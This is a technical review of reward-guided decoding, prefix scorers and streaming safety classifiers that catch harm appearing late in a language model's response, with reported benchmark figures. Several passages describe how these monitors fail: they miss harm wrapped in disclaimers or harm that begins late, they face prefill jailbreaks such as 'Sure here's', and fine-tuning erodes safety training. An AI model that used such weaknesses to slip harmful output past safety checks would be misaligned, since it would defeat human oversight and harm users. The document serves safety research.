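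No published decoder seems to extend text only where a reward model's scores are unstable. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues suggest something close to this as future work, using more rollouts for uncertain candidates and stopping early when the choice is clear. A simple version could use 2,400 tokens to write three 20-token continuations of each of 40 candidates, then check how much the scores change. If five candidates had unstable scores, eight full rollouts from each would add 4,000 tokens. The total would be 6,400 tokens, a fifth of what full lookahead would use.

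Such a decoder would have to average scores over several tokens, because the token-to-token swings Nikulkov measured would make almost every prefix look unstable. It would also share the weakness Berliner found in chess programs. If the harm begins 30 tokens later, the scores may hold steady for the first 20, and the decoder will treat the prefix as stable.

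## Can a scorer be trained to judge unfinished text?

Rollouts give a usable score for a prefix, but the decoder has to run new ones for every response. A developer can instead sample continuations once, in advance, and train a network to predict how they turn out. The decoder can then score a prefix by running the network once. Other training methods avoid rollouts and use only existing preference data. The score means something different under each method, so each leads a decoder into different mistakes.

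### Learning from sampled endings

FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have a wanted property, such as a formal style. Controlled Decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues at Google, applied the idea to rewards. The base model finishes each training prefix p with a continuation c, an ordinary reward model scores the result, and training minimises

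loss = ( V(p) − r(p + c) )²

Here V(p) is the network's score for the prefix. A single continuation gives a noisy target, but with enough data, training on squared error makes the network predict the average outcome, which is the expected reward. Hariri and colleagues describe similar models for mathematics, which estimate how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct solution.

The rollouts come from a particular base model. Rashid and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a developer who changes the base model has to sample new rollouts and retrain the scorer.

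Rollouts also require a way to judge the completed text. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) use rollouts for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and for qualities such as how engaging a worked solution is, which a language model judges. But for general questions, where an answer has no clear steps, they instead score prefixes with a reward model trained on complete responses.

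### Giving a prefix the label of the whole response

Rashid and colleagues' 2024 method needs no rollouts. It takes a pair of responses from the preference data, cuts both after i tokens, and assumes that the preferred response also has the preferred prefix:

loss = −log σ( r(first i tokens of y⁺) − r(first i tokens of y⁻) )

Prefix scores now appear in the loss, so training can no longer leave them arbitrary. Rashid and colleagues prove what they come to mean with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. For two prefixes p and q,

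σ( r(p) − r(q) ) = probability that a response starting with p beats one starting with q

The score therefore reflects how often a prefix wins, and the size of each win matters only if it makes the judges' choice more certain. Take the earlier prefixes P, which leads to 9 or 1, and Q, which always leads to 6. If judges always pick the response with the higher reward, P beats Q half the time. P and Q then get the same score, although P's expected reward is a point lower. (Win rates among three prefixes can also form a cycle, and then no set of scores fits them all.)

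The decoder uses these scores as ARGS does, adding them to the base model's log-probabilities. Rashid and colleagues work out which distribution it then samples from. For each length i, there is a separate target distribution over prefixes of that length:

target_i(p) ∝ base(p) · exp( r(p)/β )

If p has i − 1 tokens, the probability of the next token t is proportional to

target_i(p + t) / target_{i−1}(p)

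The two targets in this ratio are different policies. If they came from one distribution over whole responses, the ratio would be exactly the probability of t after p. As it is, the probabilities that the first policy gives to all one-token extensions of p don't have to add up to the probability that the second gives to p. The decoder therefore doesn't sample from the usual target over whole responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this because the exact calculation is infeasible.

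They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful-and-harmless dialogue, and tested it again in 2025 with other models. A separate reward model scored the finished responses:

| Method | Summaries, 2024 | Dialogue, 2024 | Summaries, 2025 | Dialogue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| ARGS with an ordinary reward model | 1.57 | −0.97 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
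| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Inherited labels | 2.36 | −0.88 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Best extension | not tested | not tested | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | not tested | not tested |

Scores are comparable only within a column. Most standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.3, so the method with inherited labels clearly beats ARGS only on the 2024 summaries. On dialogue in 2024, best-of-10 did much better than every method that scored prefixes.

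Controlled Decoding scored below ARGS in all four columns, even though its target is well defined, unlike an ordinary reward model's prefix scores. Its competitors ran these tests, and most of the gaps are small. The best token-by-token method in Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 comparison used a trained value function, so the poor results may come from how Rashid and colleagues trained or tuned Controlled Decoding.

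### Do inherited labels blame innocent openings?

A response can lose a comparison because of its last paragraph, and labels inherited from the full response then mark its first sentence as worse too. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) located the first mistake in each of 3,000 incorrect mathematics solutions. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the mistake, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the solution.

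Liu and colleagues also found that, on 8 of the 30 contest questions in the test, a model failed 32 times in a row but eventually answered correctly when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sampled 32 continuations from each correct part, which gave the model up to about 1,000 further attempts per question. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 attempts in a row, but almost no chance of failing 1,000.

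Giving a correct opening a low score is a mistake only if the score should measure the quality of the text so far. If the score should predict the outcome, a correct opening that usually leads to a wrong answer should get a low score. Labels inherited from whole responses are noisy evidence about outcomes, but the noise averages out when similar openings appear in both winning and losing responses. In the weight-loss example, opening A was harmless but led to dangerous advice 30% of the time. A scorer could learn to give it a lower score from the labels of whole responses.

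A more serious problem is that the averages depend on which responses are in the data. In 2025, Rashid and colleagues gave a counterexample to their own earlier method. Suppose the best response shares its opening with two poor ones. The data contain three comparisons, in which the best response beats a mediocre one and the mediocre one beats each poor one. The best response's opening has won once and lost twice, so its score is log 2 (about 0.69) lower than that of the mediocre response's opening. A decoder that follows these scores discards the best response's opening.

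Xie and colleagues try to clean the labels. Their method, SP-PRM, asks an ordinary reward model which of the two prefixes is better. If its answer contradicts the inherited label, they drop the pair. Otherwise the pair gets a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy of the probability that the reward model's scores imply:

probability = σ(score gap)

A pair with almost no gap gets a weight of 1.4, one with a gap of 2 gets 2.7, and one with a gap of 4 gets 11.1. Training therefore relies most on the pairs where the reward model is most confident.

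To see what the filter adds, Xie and colleagues also trained a scorer with plain inherited labels. They used each scorer in ARGS and had GPT-4 compare the responses with unsteered ones:

| Scorer used in ARGS | Wins and ties, 3-billion-parameter model | Wins and ties, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| Plain inherited labels | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| SP-PRM | 57.0% | 55.3% |

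Each percentage appears to come from about 300 comparisons, so its standard error is about 3 points. Plain inheritance made the smaller model's responses clearly worse, and the scorer sometimes steered the model into broken, repetitive phrases. SP-PRM avoided this damage but did little better than the ordinary reward model. Its gain was larger in a search over longer chunks of text, where the smaller model's result rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. On school mathematics, ARGS with an ordinary reward model lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5%. SP-PRM raised it to 52.5%, still below the unsteered model.

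The filter also has a safety flaw. It removes the examples that could train a scorer to account for late harm whenever the ordinary reward model already has the bias that causes the problem, a preference for cautious-sounding openings. Suppose that a response with cautious opening A loses to one with opening B because A's ending is dangerous. Opening B inherits the better label, but the ordinary reward model scores opening A higher for its tone, so SP-PRM drops the pair. It keeps the pairs where A's response won.

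### Scoring by the best extension

Rashid and colleagues' 2025 method, FaRMA, avoids the frequency problem by scoring each prefix by the best reward reachable from it. Searching every ending is impossible, so they use a rule that links neighbouring prefixes:

V(p) = max over next tokens t of V(p + t)

If this rule holds at every step, the best final reward passes back through the whole response. Training alternates between minimizing the usual preference loss on finished responses and minimizing half the squared difference between the two sides of the rule.

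Computing the maximum would normally require running the network once for every token in the vocabulary. Rashid and colleagues therefore built a scorer that reads a prefix and returns scores for all possible next tokens at once, which also makes decoding faster. On the 2025 summaries, generation took 5 minutes with FaRMA and 32 with ARGS, and FaRMA earned the highest reward of any method that leaves the base model unchanged. On dialogue, Cascade Reward Sampling earned slightly more reward than FaRMA, 1.92 against 1.80.

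Taking the maximum introduces its own error. The data usually show only one or a few next tokens after a given prefix, so most of the scores in the maximum are guesses. If 50,000 guesses had independent, bell-shaped errors, the largest error would be more than four standard deviations above zero. Repeating the rule at every token could then pass inflated scores back to the opening. FaRMA's good results suggest that these errors didn't ruin the method in practice, but Rashid and colleagues don't report how closely its scores match those of the best endings a decoder can find.

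### Scores from a preference-tuned model

The DPO scores that helped TreeBoN come from comparing a language model before and after preference training. Without TreeBoN's position weights, the score of a prefix is

score(p) = β · log( trained(p) / base(p) )

If training reaches the usual target distribution exactly, this score has a precise meaning. The target probability of a prefix is base(p) · exp( soft(p)/β ), divided by the same expression for the empty response. The formula therefore simplifies to

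score(p) = soft(p) − soft(empty response)

The second term is the same for every prefix of a given prompt, so the score ranks prefixes by their soft values, as the target requires.

DPO's prefix scores aren't arbitrary, even though it also trains only on finished responses. The probability of a prefix must equal the total probability of all the responses that begin with it, so training that determines the probabilities of finished responses also determines those of prefixes. An ordinary reward model's scores have no such constraint. With limited data, DPO training determines these probabilities only approximately, since no training set covers more than a tiny share of the possible responses.

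### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Nikulkov keeps the ordinary preference loss on finished responses and adds two terms that make earlier scores predict the last one. For a response of K tokens, let r_k be the reward model's score after k tokens, so that r_K is the final score. The added terms are

lookahead = Σ ( r_k − r_K )²

smoothness = Σ ( r_k − r_{k+1} )²

with each sum running over all the unfinished prefixes. In both terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and changes only the earlier one. The aim is to stop the model from reducing the loss by adjusting its judgement of finished responses to fit its guesses about prefixes. (Nikulkov reports that accuracy on whole responses falls faster without this precaution, but the published figures show the opposite at six of the seven settings.)

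The lookahead term is a form of Monte Carlo learning, which adjusts an estimate toward the outcome that actually followed. AlphaZero's network learned from game results in the same way. Here the model's own final score replaces the game result, so if the data contain both good and bad continuations of a prefix, the model should learn to give that prefix the average of their final scores.

The smoothness term is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate is trained towards the next one. If a false statement lowers the score at token 200, training moves the score at token 199 towards the lower value, then the score at token 198, and so on. This spreads information backwards with less noise than waiting for the end of the text, but it also spreads any errors in the later estimates.

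Both terms have small weights, 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness, because larger weights can make the scorer less accurate on finished responses. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, using only the lookahead term with a weight of 1 cut that accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%.

Nikulkov trained the same base models in four ways and tested how often each resulting model picked the better response when given only the first half of each. TC-λ is an earlier method that also rewards consistency over time.

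| Model | Ordinary reward model | TC-λ | DPO score | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 75.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% | not tested | 78.3% | 88.9% |

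The coherent models were as accurate as ordinary ones on whole responses, where the DPO scores were 6 to 11 points less accurate. On first halves, the DPO scores did much better than the coherent models at the two smallest sizes.

The method therefore seems to need a large model, which is a drawback because a decoder runs its scorer so often. But model size may not be the only cause of the difference. Nikulkov used batches of 32 pairs for models with up to 8 billion parameters and batches of 16 for the two largest, which doubles the number of training updates. TC-λ also improved sharply between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Nobody has reported results for the smaller models trained with batches of 16.

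In examples, the score falls when an error appears. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contains 10 instead of 8, the score drops at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow. When a model correctly names Rome as the capital of Italy, the score drops if it adds "GA", which turns the answer into a city in Georgia. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 out of 100 and one trained on general preferences scored 23.7, while the best model trained on labelled steps reached 78.3. A scorer that judges first halves accurately therefore may not be able to find the error.

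Nikulkov says the scores only approximate the expected reward. They become more accurate as the response grows, but often jump at the end token because, Nikulkov explains, the response could still add something right or wrong until then.

Nikulkov used the scorer to train a language model but didn't test the scorer in a reward-guided decoder, so we don't know whether 88.9% accuracy on first halves would improve the decoder's responses.

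### What if steering changes who writes the rest?

An expected reward is correct only for a particular way of continuing the text. Controlled Decoding learns from the unsteered base model, and Nikulkov's scorer learns from whichever models wrote the training data. Once a decoder uses either score, it changes the continuations whose reward the score was meant to predict. Training a new scorer on steered text doesn't fully solve this, because the new scorer changes the steering again.

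*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proves that the mismatch can be harmless. Its reward is 1 if the finished response is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the value V of a prefix is the chance that the unsteered base model finishes it safely. At each step, the decoder blocks every token that would take V below a threshold c. It then samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

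If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lead to values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the average value is 0.825. With c = 0.8, the decoder blocks the third token, and the average of the other two is 0.93. Blocking can never lower the average, because every blocked token has a lower value than every token that remains. The same is true at each later step. Working back from the end of the response, we find that the steered decoder's chance of a safe response is at least the original decoder's value, V, at every prefix it reaches, so V is a cautious estimate for the steered decoder.

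This accounts for harm that appears late, because the reward counts harm anywhere in the finished response. Opening A in the weight-loss example has a V of 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 would block it even though its wording is harmless.

The paper also limits how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the base model is safe with the same probability s on every prompt, the share of safe responses affected is at most

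( c/(1 − c) ) · ( (1 − s)/s )

With s = 0.95, this is 5.3% for c = 0.5 and 21% for c = 0.8.

Both proofs need the exact values, which nobody has. For a learned scorer, the paper sets the threshold c using a separate collection of safe responses, which restores control over unnecessary interference but not the safety guarantee. An error in the scores affects a filter only if it moves a token across c, whereas every error affects a decoder that multiplies probabilities by exp(λV). If λ = 10 and the values may be wrong by up to 0.1, that decoder can put up to 46% of the probability on the wrong tokens. With errors of that size, the filter makes no mistakes if no true value lies within 0.1 of c, but it can do worse than the other decoder if many values lie close to c.

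There is also some practical evidence that a scorer can still work when the model generating the text changes. Nikulkov used a frozen coherent model to supply expected rewards while training a language model, which then scored about as well as one trained with a constantly updated value model. But the frozen scorer also kept the language model closer to its starting point, with a 26% lower KL divergence, so the scorer was tested on a smaller change.

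### An average can hide a rare disaster

Suppose that one prefix leads to a reward of 7 in 99% of cases and to −50 in the other 1%. A second prefix always leads to 6. The expected reward of the first is

0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−50) = 6.43

A perfect expected-reward scorer therefore prefers the prefix with the rare disaster. The disaster would have to be worse than −93, or happen more than 1.75% of the time, to reverse the choice. Other targets hide it even better:

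| Score | Risky prefix | Safe prefix | Preferred prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 6.43 | 6 | Risky |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 6.99 | 6 | Risky |
| Best extension | 7 | 6 | Risky |
| Win rate against the other prefix | 99% | 1% | Risky |
| Average of the worst 5% of endings | −4.4 | 6 | Safe |
| Worst case | −50 | 6 | Safe |

The win rate assumes that judges always pick the response with the higher reward. It would be the same if the bad ending were worth 5 instead of −50, so a scorer can't learn from inherited labels how bad that ending is.

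If −50 really measures how bad the disaster is, a defender of expected rewards can fairly argue that the decoder is right to prefer 6.43 to 6, and that anyone who disagrees should give the disaster a lower reward. But ordinary reward models don't learn such a scale. Once the preferred response scores five points higher than the other, the preference loss already gives the human choice a probability of 99.3%, so further training hardly separates them, however dangerous the worse one is. In the bank-hacking example from Sun and colleagues, the refusal finished at 8.19 and the harmful draft at −0.50. If the disaster in the table scored −0.5 instead of −50, the risky prefix would average 6.93.

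Scoring the chance of harm separately avoids having to put harm and helpfulness on one scale. The value filter would block the risky prefix with a threshold of 0.995, but only if the scorer could distinguish a 99% chance of safety from 100%. This is hard to learn because 16 rollouts from the risky prefix show no disaster 85% of the time. Some labelling methods also discard the size of the risk. For qualities that a language model judges, Shen and colleagues label a step positive if more than half of its rollouts are good, so steps with a 1% risk and a 40% risk get the same label.

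### Scorers that report their own uncertainty

Several scorers from 2026 return more than one number. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which gives each prefix a predicted chance of success μ and a concentration κ that says how firmly the data support the prediction. Its training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded. An ordinary process reward model treats 12 successes as a target of exactly 0.75, although another 16 rollouts might give 10 or 14. BetaPRM instead learns a range of plausible success rates that makes the observed count likely. The standard deviation of that range is

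σ = √( μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1) )

With μ = 0.8, σ is 0.18 for κ = 4 and 0.04 for κ = 99. One way to use σ is to subtract it from μ, which gives scores of 0.62 and 0.76, so the better-supported prefix ranks higher.

In best-of-16 selection on visual mathematics problems, BetaPRM improved average accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 points over a standard process reward model, depending on the network. A decoder that also used σ to decide when to stop and which prefixes to rework was slightly more accurate than ordinary best-of-16 and used 17% to 34% fewer tokens.

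*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) separates uncertainty about the scorer from uncertainty about the model that will write the rest of the text. Modelling both kinds of uncertainty improved the predicted rewards and the selected answers on reasoning tasks that combine text and images.

Such an uncertainty estimate doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters by itself. If a scorer estimates with high confidence that a prefix succeeds 99% of the time, its σ is close to zero, but the remaining 1% is as dangerous as before. A decoder needs an estimate of how the outcomes are spread as well as how reliable the prediction is.

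*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to this. It notes that process reward models are often overconfident about success, and trains a quantile function, which gives an estimate at any chosen confidence level. If a scorer learned such a function for final rewards, a cautious decoder could compare prefixes by their low quantiles. The chosen quantile would still have to be low enough to reveal the bad outcomes, since the risky prefix has a reward of 7 at the 5% level and −50 at the 0.5% level.

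### Tests on late harm

No published test of these methods reports where in a response harm began. BetaPRM and the October scorer were tested only on reasoning problems. Nikulkov reports safety scores for whole responses. On these, the largest coherent model scored 92.9, about the same as the ordinary model's 93.1. The value-filtering paper measures the safety of finished responses, which includes late harm but doesn't separate it from harm at the start.

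Xie and colleagues tested SP-PRM on AdvBench, adding "Sure here's" after each request to encourage a harmful reply from the first words. SP-PRM lowered attack success by 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with the same decoders using an ordinary reward model. The largest reduction was for best-of-64, which scores only finished responses, so better judgement of unfinished text can't explain the whole improvement.

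A scorer can also look accurate without learning anything about harm that begins later in a response. In the harmful responses that Kavumba and colleagues studied, harm began in the first sentence 91% of the time. On data with the same proportion, a scorer that recognised only harmful first sentences would still catch 91% of the harmful responses.

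## Can late harm be predicted or caught before the reader sees it?

The opening of a response may show how it will end. If it doesn't, a system can keep checking the response as the model writes it and control when the reader sees it.

### What the first token reveals

*ForeSight* takes prediction to its limit, forecasting after a single token whether the finished response will be harmful. That token may be only "I" or "The", so the method reads the language model's hidden states instead, which are the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to the next token. Building the forecaster takes four steps:

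1. The language model answers each prompt in full, and three other models judge the answer. Only answers on which all three agree go into the data.
2. For each layer, a simple classifier learns to predict the verdict from the hidden state after the first token. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero.
3. The method keeps the numbers with the largest weights and averages those that rise and fall together across prompts.
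4. A small neural network reads the averages from all the layers and returns a probability of harm.

On one set of prompts, the selection and averaging cut the input from 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy from 74% to 79%.

The tests covered two language models and five sets of risky prompts. They used F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed harm and false alarms. ForeSight scored 64 to 79 with Llama-3.1-8B and 72 to 83 with Qwen3-8B. In nine of the ten pairings of model and prompt set, it beat every alternative, including safety classifiers given the prompt and the first ten tokens.

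The top score of 83 is weak evidence because Qwen3-8B rarely gave harmful answers to those prompts. The published figures are consistent with a test of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, in which ForeSight caught the harmful response and raised one false alarm.

Llama's results are more informative because it gave more harmful answers. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but its accuracy and F1 on the HarmEval prompts are consistent with 27 harmful responses caught, 41 harmless ones passed and 18 mistakes. One of the rival methods seems to have flagged nothing, which would put the number of harmful responses at 34. If so, ForeSight missed 7 of 34 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 52 harmless ones, an error rate of about 21% for each group. These were the clear cases, because the test left out the 122 of Llama's 550 answers on which the judges had disagreed.

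ForeSight is less accurate on new kinds of prompt. When it was trained on one prompt set and tested on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59 for Llama and between 59 and 72 for Qwen. This F1 appears to be an average over harmful and harmless responses, on which random guessing scores 50 at best. For Llama, some versions of ForeSight learned almost nothing that carried over to the other prompt sets.

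ForeSight sometimes flags a safe reply because the request sounded dangerous. It also misses harmful content that comes with warnings or disclaimers, like the content that can follow the cautious opening in the weight-loss example. A reward-guided decoder that favours cautious openings would therefore produce more of the responses that are hardest for a forecaster like this to classify. No one seems to have published a test of such a forecaster on guided responses.

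### Why openings are informative

Much of the information in the first token is probably about whether the model will refuse. In the 2024 paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. A model without safety training tended to continue a refusal when they gave it the first words. So refusals appear early, and safety training has much less influence on the rest of a response that opens without one. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by also training them on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

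Later work suggests that the weakness comes partly from adding safety so late in training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters. When a model had ordinary pretraining followed by safety training, a little further training on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the success rate of attacks on it, to 38.8%. When the pretraining data also included rewritten harmful web text, refusals and moral lessons, the rate after the same mathematics training was 20.0%.

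The early signal persists after the first token. In *ForeSight*'s tests, a classifier trained on first-token hidden states still worked at later positions. Its performance held steady for Llama but declined for Qwen as the response went on. The classifier did worse on the hidden state just before the first token, so the first token adds information that the prompt alone doesn't reveal.

### Classifiers that read along

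A streaming safety classifier gives a new verdict after each token or sentence. The easiest way to build one is to run a classifier trained on whole responses on every prefix, but this fails in much the same way as using an ordinary reward model to guide decoding.

Li, Sheng and colleagues measured how often classifiers flag harmless responses. Their classifier with 7 billion parameters flagged 7% of them when it read each response once, at the end. When it read every prefix, it flagged 37% of them at some point. Smaller classifiers that read every prefix flagged fewer, 12% with 0.5 billion parameters and 21% with 1.5 billion. Reading every prefix raises more false alarms partly because a classifier that checks a response hundreds of times has hundreds of chances to make a mistake.

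They then trained a classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, for this task. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each training response, and a program labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The monitor learned to predict both these word labels and the verdict on the whole response. Training penalized it for classifying a response as harmful but none of its words as harmful. The 7-billion-parameter version flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 2.8% of harmful ones.

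The monitor stops a response once it has counted k harmful tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases the share of alarms that are correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowers the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after 18% of its tokens, or about 75 words for a response of average length in this dataset. A reader who sees text as it is generated has already read those words.

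In one example of late harm, the response begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages communities, then turns with a "However" to a step-by-step guide for anyone still determined to poach. The monitor detected the change at the word "However".

### "Harmful so far" and "will be harmful"

Classifiers trained on prefixes differ in what their labels mean. A "harmful so far" label describes only the text already written. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic way to produce such labels, in which several language models continue each prefix and a safety classifier checks the results. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe, a large language model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next, so an innocent opening that nearly always leads to harm is still labeled safe. The first token at which the prefix fails both tests marks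 the start of the harm.

Whether a partial text will become harmful depends on how it continues. To produce labels for their forecaster, StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of four language models, scored all 16 for harm and used the average as the label. StreamGuard is therefore a value function that predicts harm instead of reward.

Some classifiers are trained with every prefix labeled according to the verdict on the whole response. Kavumba and colleagues place Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in this group, and object that such labels mark harmless first words like "The" as unsafe. As with inherited preference labels, though, this noise should average out over many responses. *Kelp* also needs only labels for whole responses, and it had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version in most comparisons.

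In the weight-loss example, the cautious opening A would get a "harmful so far" label of 0 and a forecast of 0.3. A system that stops a response when the forecast exceeds 0.5 would let A through. With a threshold of 0.25, it would stop A, but it would discard seven harmless answers for every three harmful ones, even if the forecast were perfect. Some false alarms are unavoidable when a system acts on a forecast, because the same opening can lead to a harmless or a harmful answer.

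When Kavumba and colleagues labelled each prefix by its worst continuation instead of the average across continuations, the share of harmful responses StreamGuard missed fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

| Classifier | Meaning of the prefix label | Missed harm | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response classifier, run on every prefix | None, trained only on whole responses | 1.6% | 36.8% | Not reported |
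| Streaming Content Monitor | Harmful words, plus the final verdict | 2.8% | 2.3% | Stops after 18% of tokens on average |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | Harmful so far | 7.9% | 4.6% | 89.9% caught by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | Will be harmful | 4.9% | 4.5% | 92.6% caught by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| SentGuard | Harmful so far, by sentence | Varies by test | 7.4% | 90.5% caught within two sentences |

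Only the Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard rows come from the same tests. Forecasting looks slightly better on those tests, but the two classifiers also started from different language models and learned from different data, so the label may not explain the difference.

The timing test is also weak evidence about late harm, because harm began after the first sentence in only about 73 of the 813 responses it used. StreamGuard missed about 40 responses altogether, so StreamGuard could have missed half of the late cases and still produced these figures.

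The timing measure in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem, because it counts sentences from the start of the response rather than the start of the harm. If harm begins in sentence five, a classifier with "harmful so far" labels should not flag the response after two sentences, but this measure counts that as a failure. Training on sentence prefixes did help, raising the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on one test. General-purpose models still raised false alarms. On another test, GPT-5.5, without special training, flagged 29% of the harmless responses at some point.

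Reasoning text is harder to monitor than answers. When responses included the model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of how much harmful text reaches the user before a classifier system blocks the response. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from attempts to extract harmful content. Anthropic's researchers then took each response that the output classifier had blocked, cut it at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, and examined what remained. They concluded that the system mostly acted early enough to keep significant harmful information from the user.

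### Safe Beam Search

A decoder can also use a warning signal to choose what to write. During pretraining, Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token into harmful passages, at random positions making up about 5% of the text. Harmless passages never contained it. Their decoder, Safe Beam Search, keeps k drafts and repeats these steps:

1. Extend each draft with several likely next tokens.
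2. For each extended draft, read off the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.
4. Keep the k most probable of the rest.

The decoder looks only one token ahead, but the signal can reach further. The warnings sit at random places in a harmful passage, including places before the harm itself. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would therefore give the warning token a probability of roughly

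0.05 × probability that the passage is harmful

This is close to a "will be harmful" score. In the weight-loss example, it would be about 0.015 after opening A and 0.0025 after opening B, so the decoder would tend to drop A.

The rule's weakness is that it has no absolute threshold. If four candidates have a 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of turning harmful, it drops two that would probably have stayed harmless. If the chances are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, it keeps two that will probably turn harmful. All the candidates may also share a bad opening, which the search can't go back and replace.

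After mathematics training, the attack success rate was 8.4% with warning tokens and Safe Beam Search, compared with 20.0% with the changes to the pretraining data alone. The difference reflects both the training on warnings and the search. When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning token only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%, so the method seems to need a signal that the model learns early.

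### Final checks, delayed release and going back

An alarm's usefulness depends on how the system responds to it. When harm is rare, a system that refuses to answer after every alarm can end up blocking mostly harmless responses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful. At SentGuard's average rates, the system would catch 9 of them within two sentences and wrongly flag about 73 harmless ones. Ordinary conversations should produce fewer false alarms than these tests, which contain many sensitive topics. A system that writes a new response instead of refusing can tolerate more false alarms, because a redraw inconveniences the user much less than a refusal.

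The most thorough option is to check the finished response and generate a new one if it fails. The check covers the whole text, so late harm is no harder to detect than early harm. If 20% of responses are harmful, and the check misses 5% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, the model writes 1.3 drafts on average and 1.3% of the accepted responses are harmful. However, the user sees nothing until an entire draft has passed.

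Delayed release avoids most of that wait. SentGuard holds back each sentence until the classifier has cleared it, while the language model writes the next one. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check. At ordinary speeds, each check finishes before the next piece is ready, so only the last check adds to the total time. If the model had to pause for every check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds.

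The other approach is to go back to an earlier point and write a different continuation. *CARE*, the rollback system, did this with Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier, a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for Qwen3-4B on requests designed to draw out harmful answers. A judge model rated 85.7% of the answers safe, up from 47.5%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. With reasoning on, the share of safe answers rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the wait was 101 extra tokens.

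At 80 tokens a second, a 160-token response takes two seconds to write, and the options compare roughly as follows:

| Fallback | First words appear | Last words appear | Harm it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished response | 2.04 s | 2.04 s | Harm that the final check doesn't recognise |
| Clear each sentence while the model writes on | 0.16 s | 2.04 s | Harm that builds up over sentences already released |
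| Clear each sentence with the model paused | 0.16 s | 2.58 s | The same |
| Go back within a 40-token buffer | 0.5 s | 2.9 s on risky requests | Harm that the text before the buffer makes likely |

The gap widens as responses get longer. For a 2,000-token response, the user waits 25 seconds for the first word with a final check, but still only about 0.16 seconds with delayed release.

Delayed release works well when harm appears suddenly. In the weight-loss example, the user would read the advice to see a doctor, and the response would stop before the part about the fast. It works badly when harm builds gradually, as in the ridicule that *ADTGuard* describes. It can also stop a sound answer, such as the one that states the vaccine myth before refuting it, whereas a final check would cover both sentences.

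Going back works only if the remaining text can still be continued safely. If 30% of new continuations are harmful, five independent retries all fail 0.2% of the time. If the text before the buffer has already committed the response to a dangerous fasting plan and 95% of continuations are harmful, all five fail 77% of the time. When they all fail, the system has to abandon the response, part of which the user may have read.

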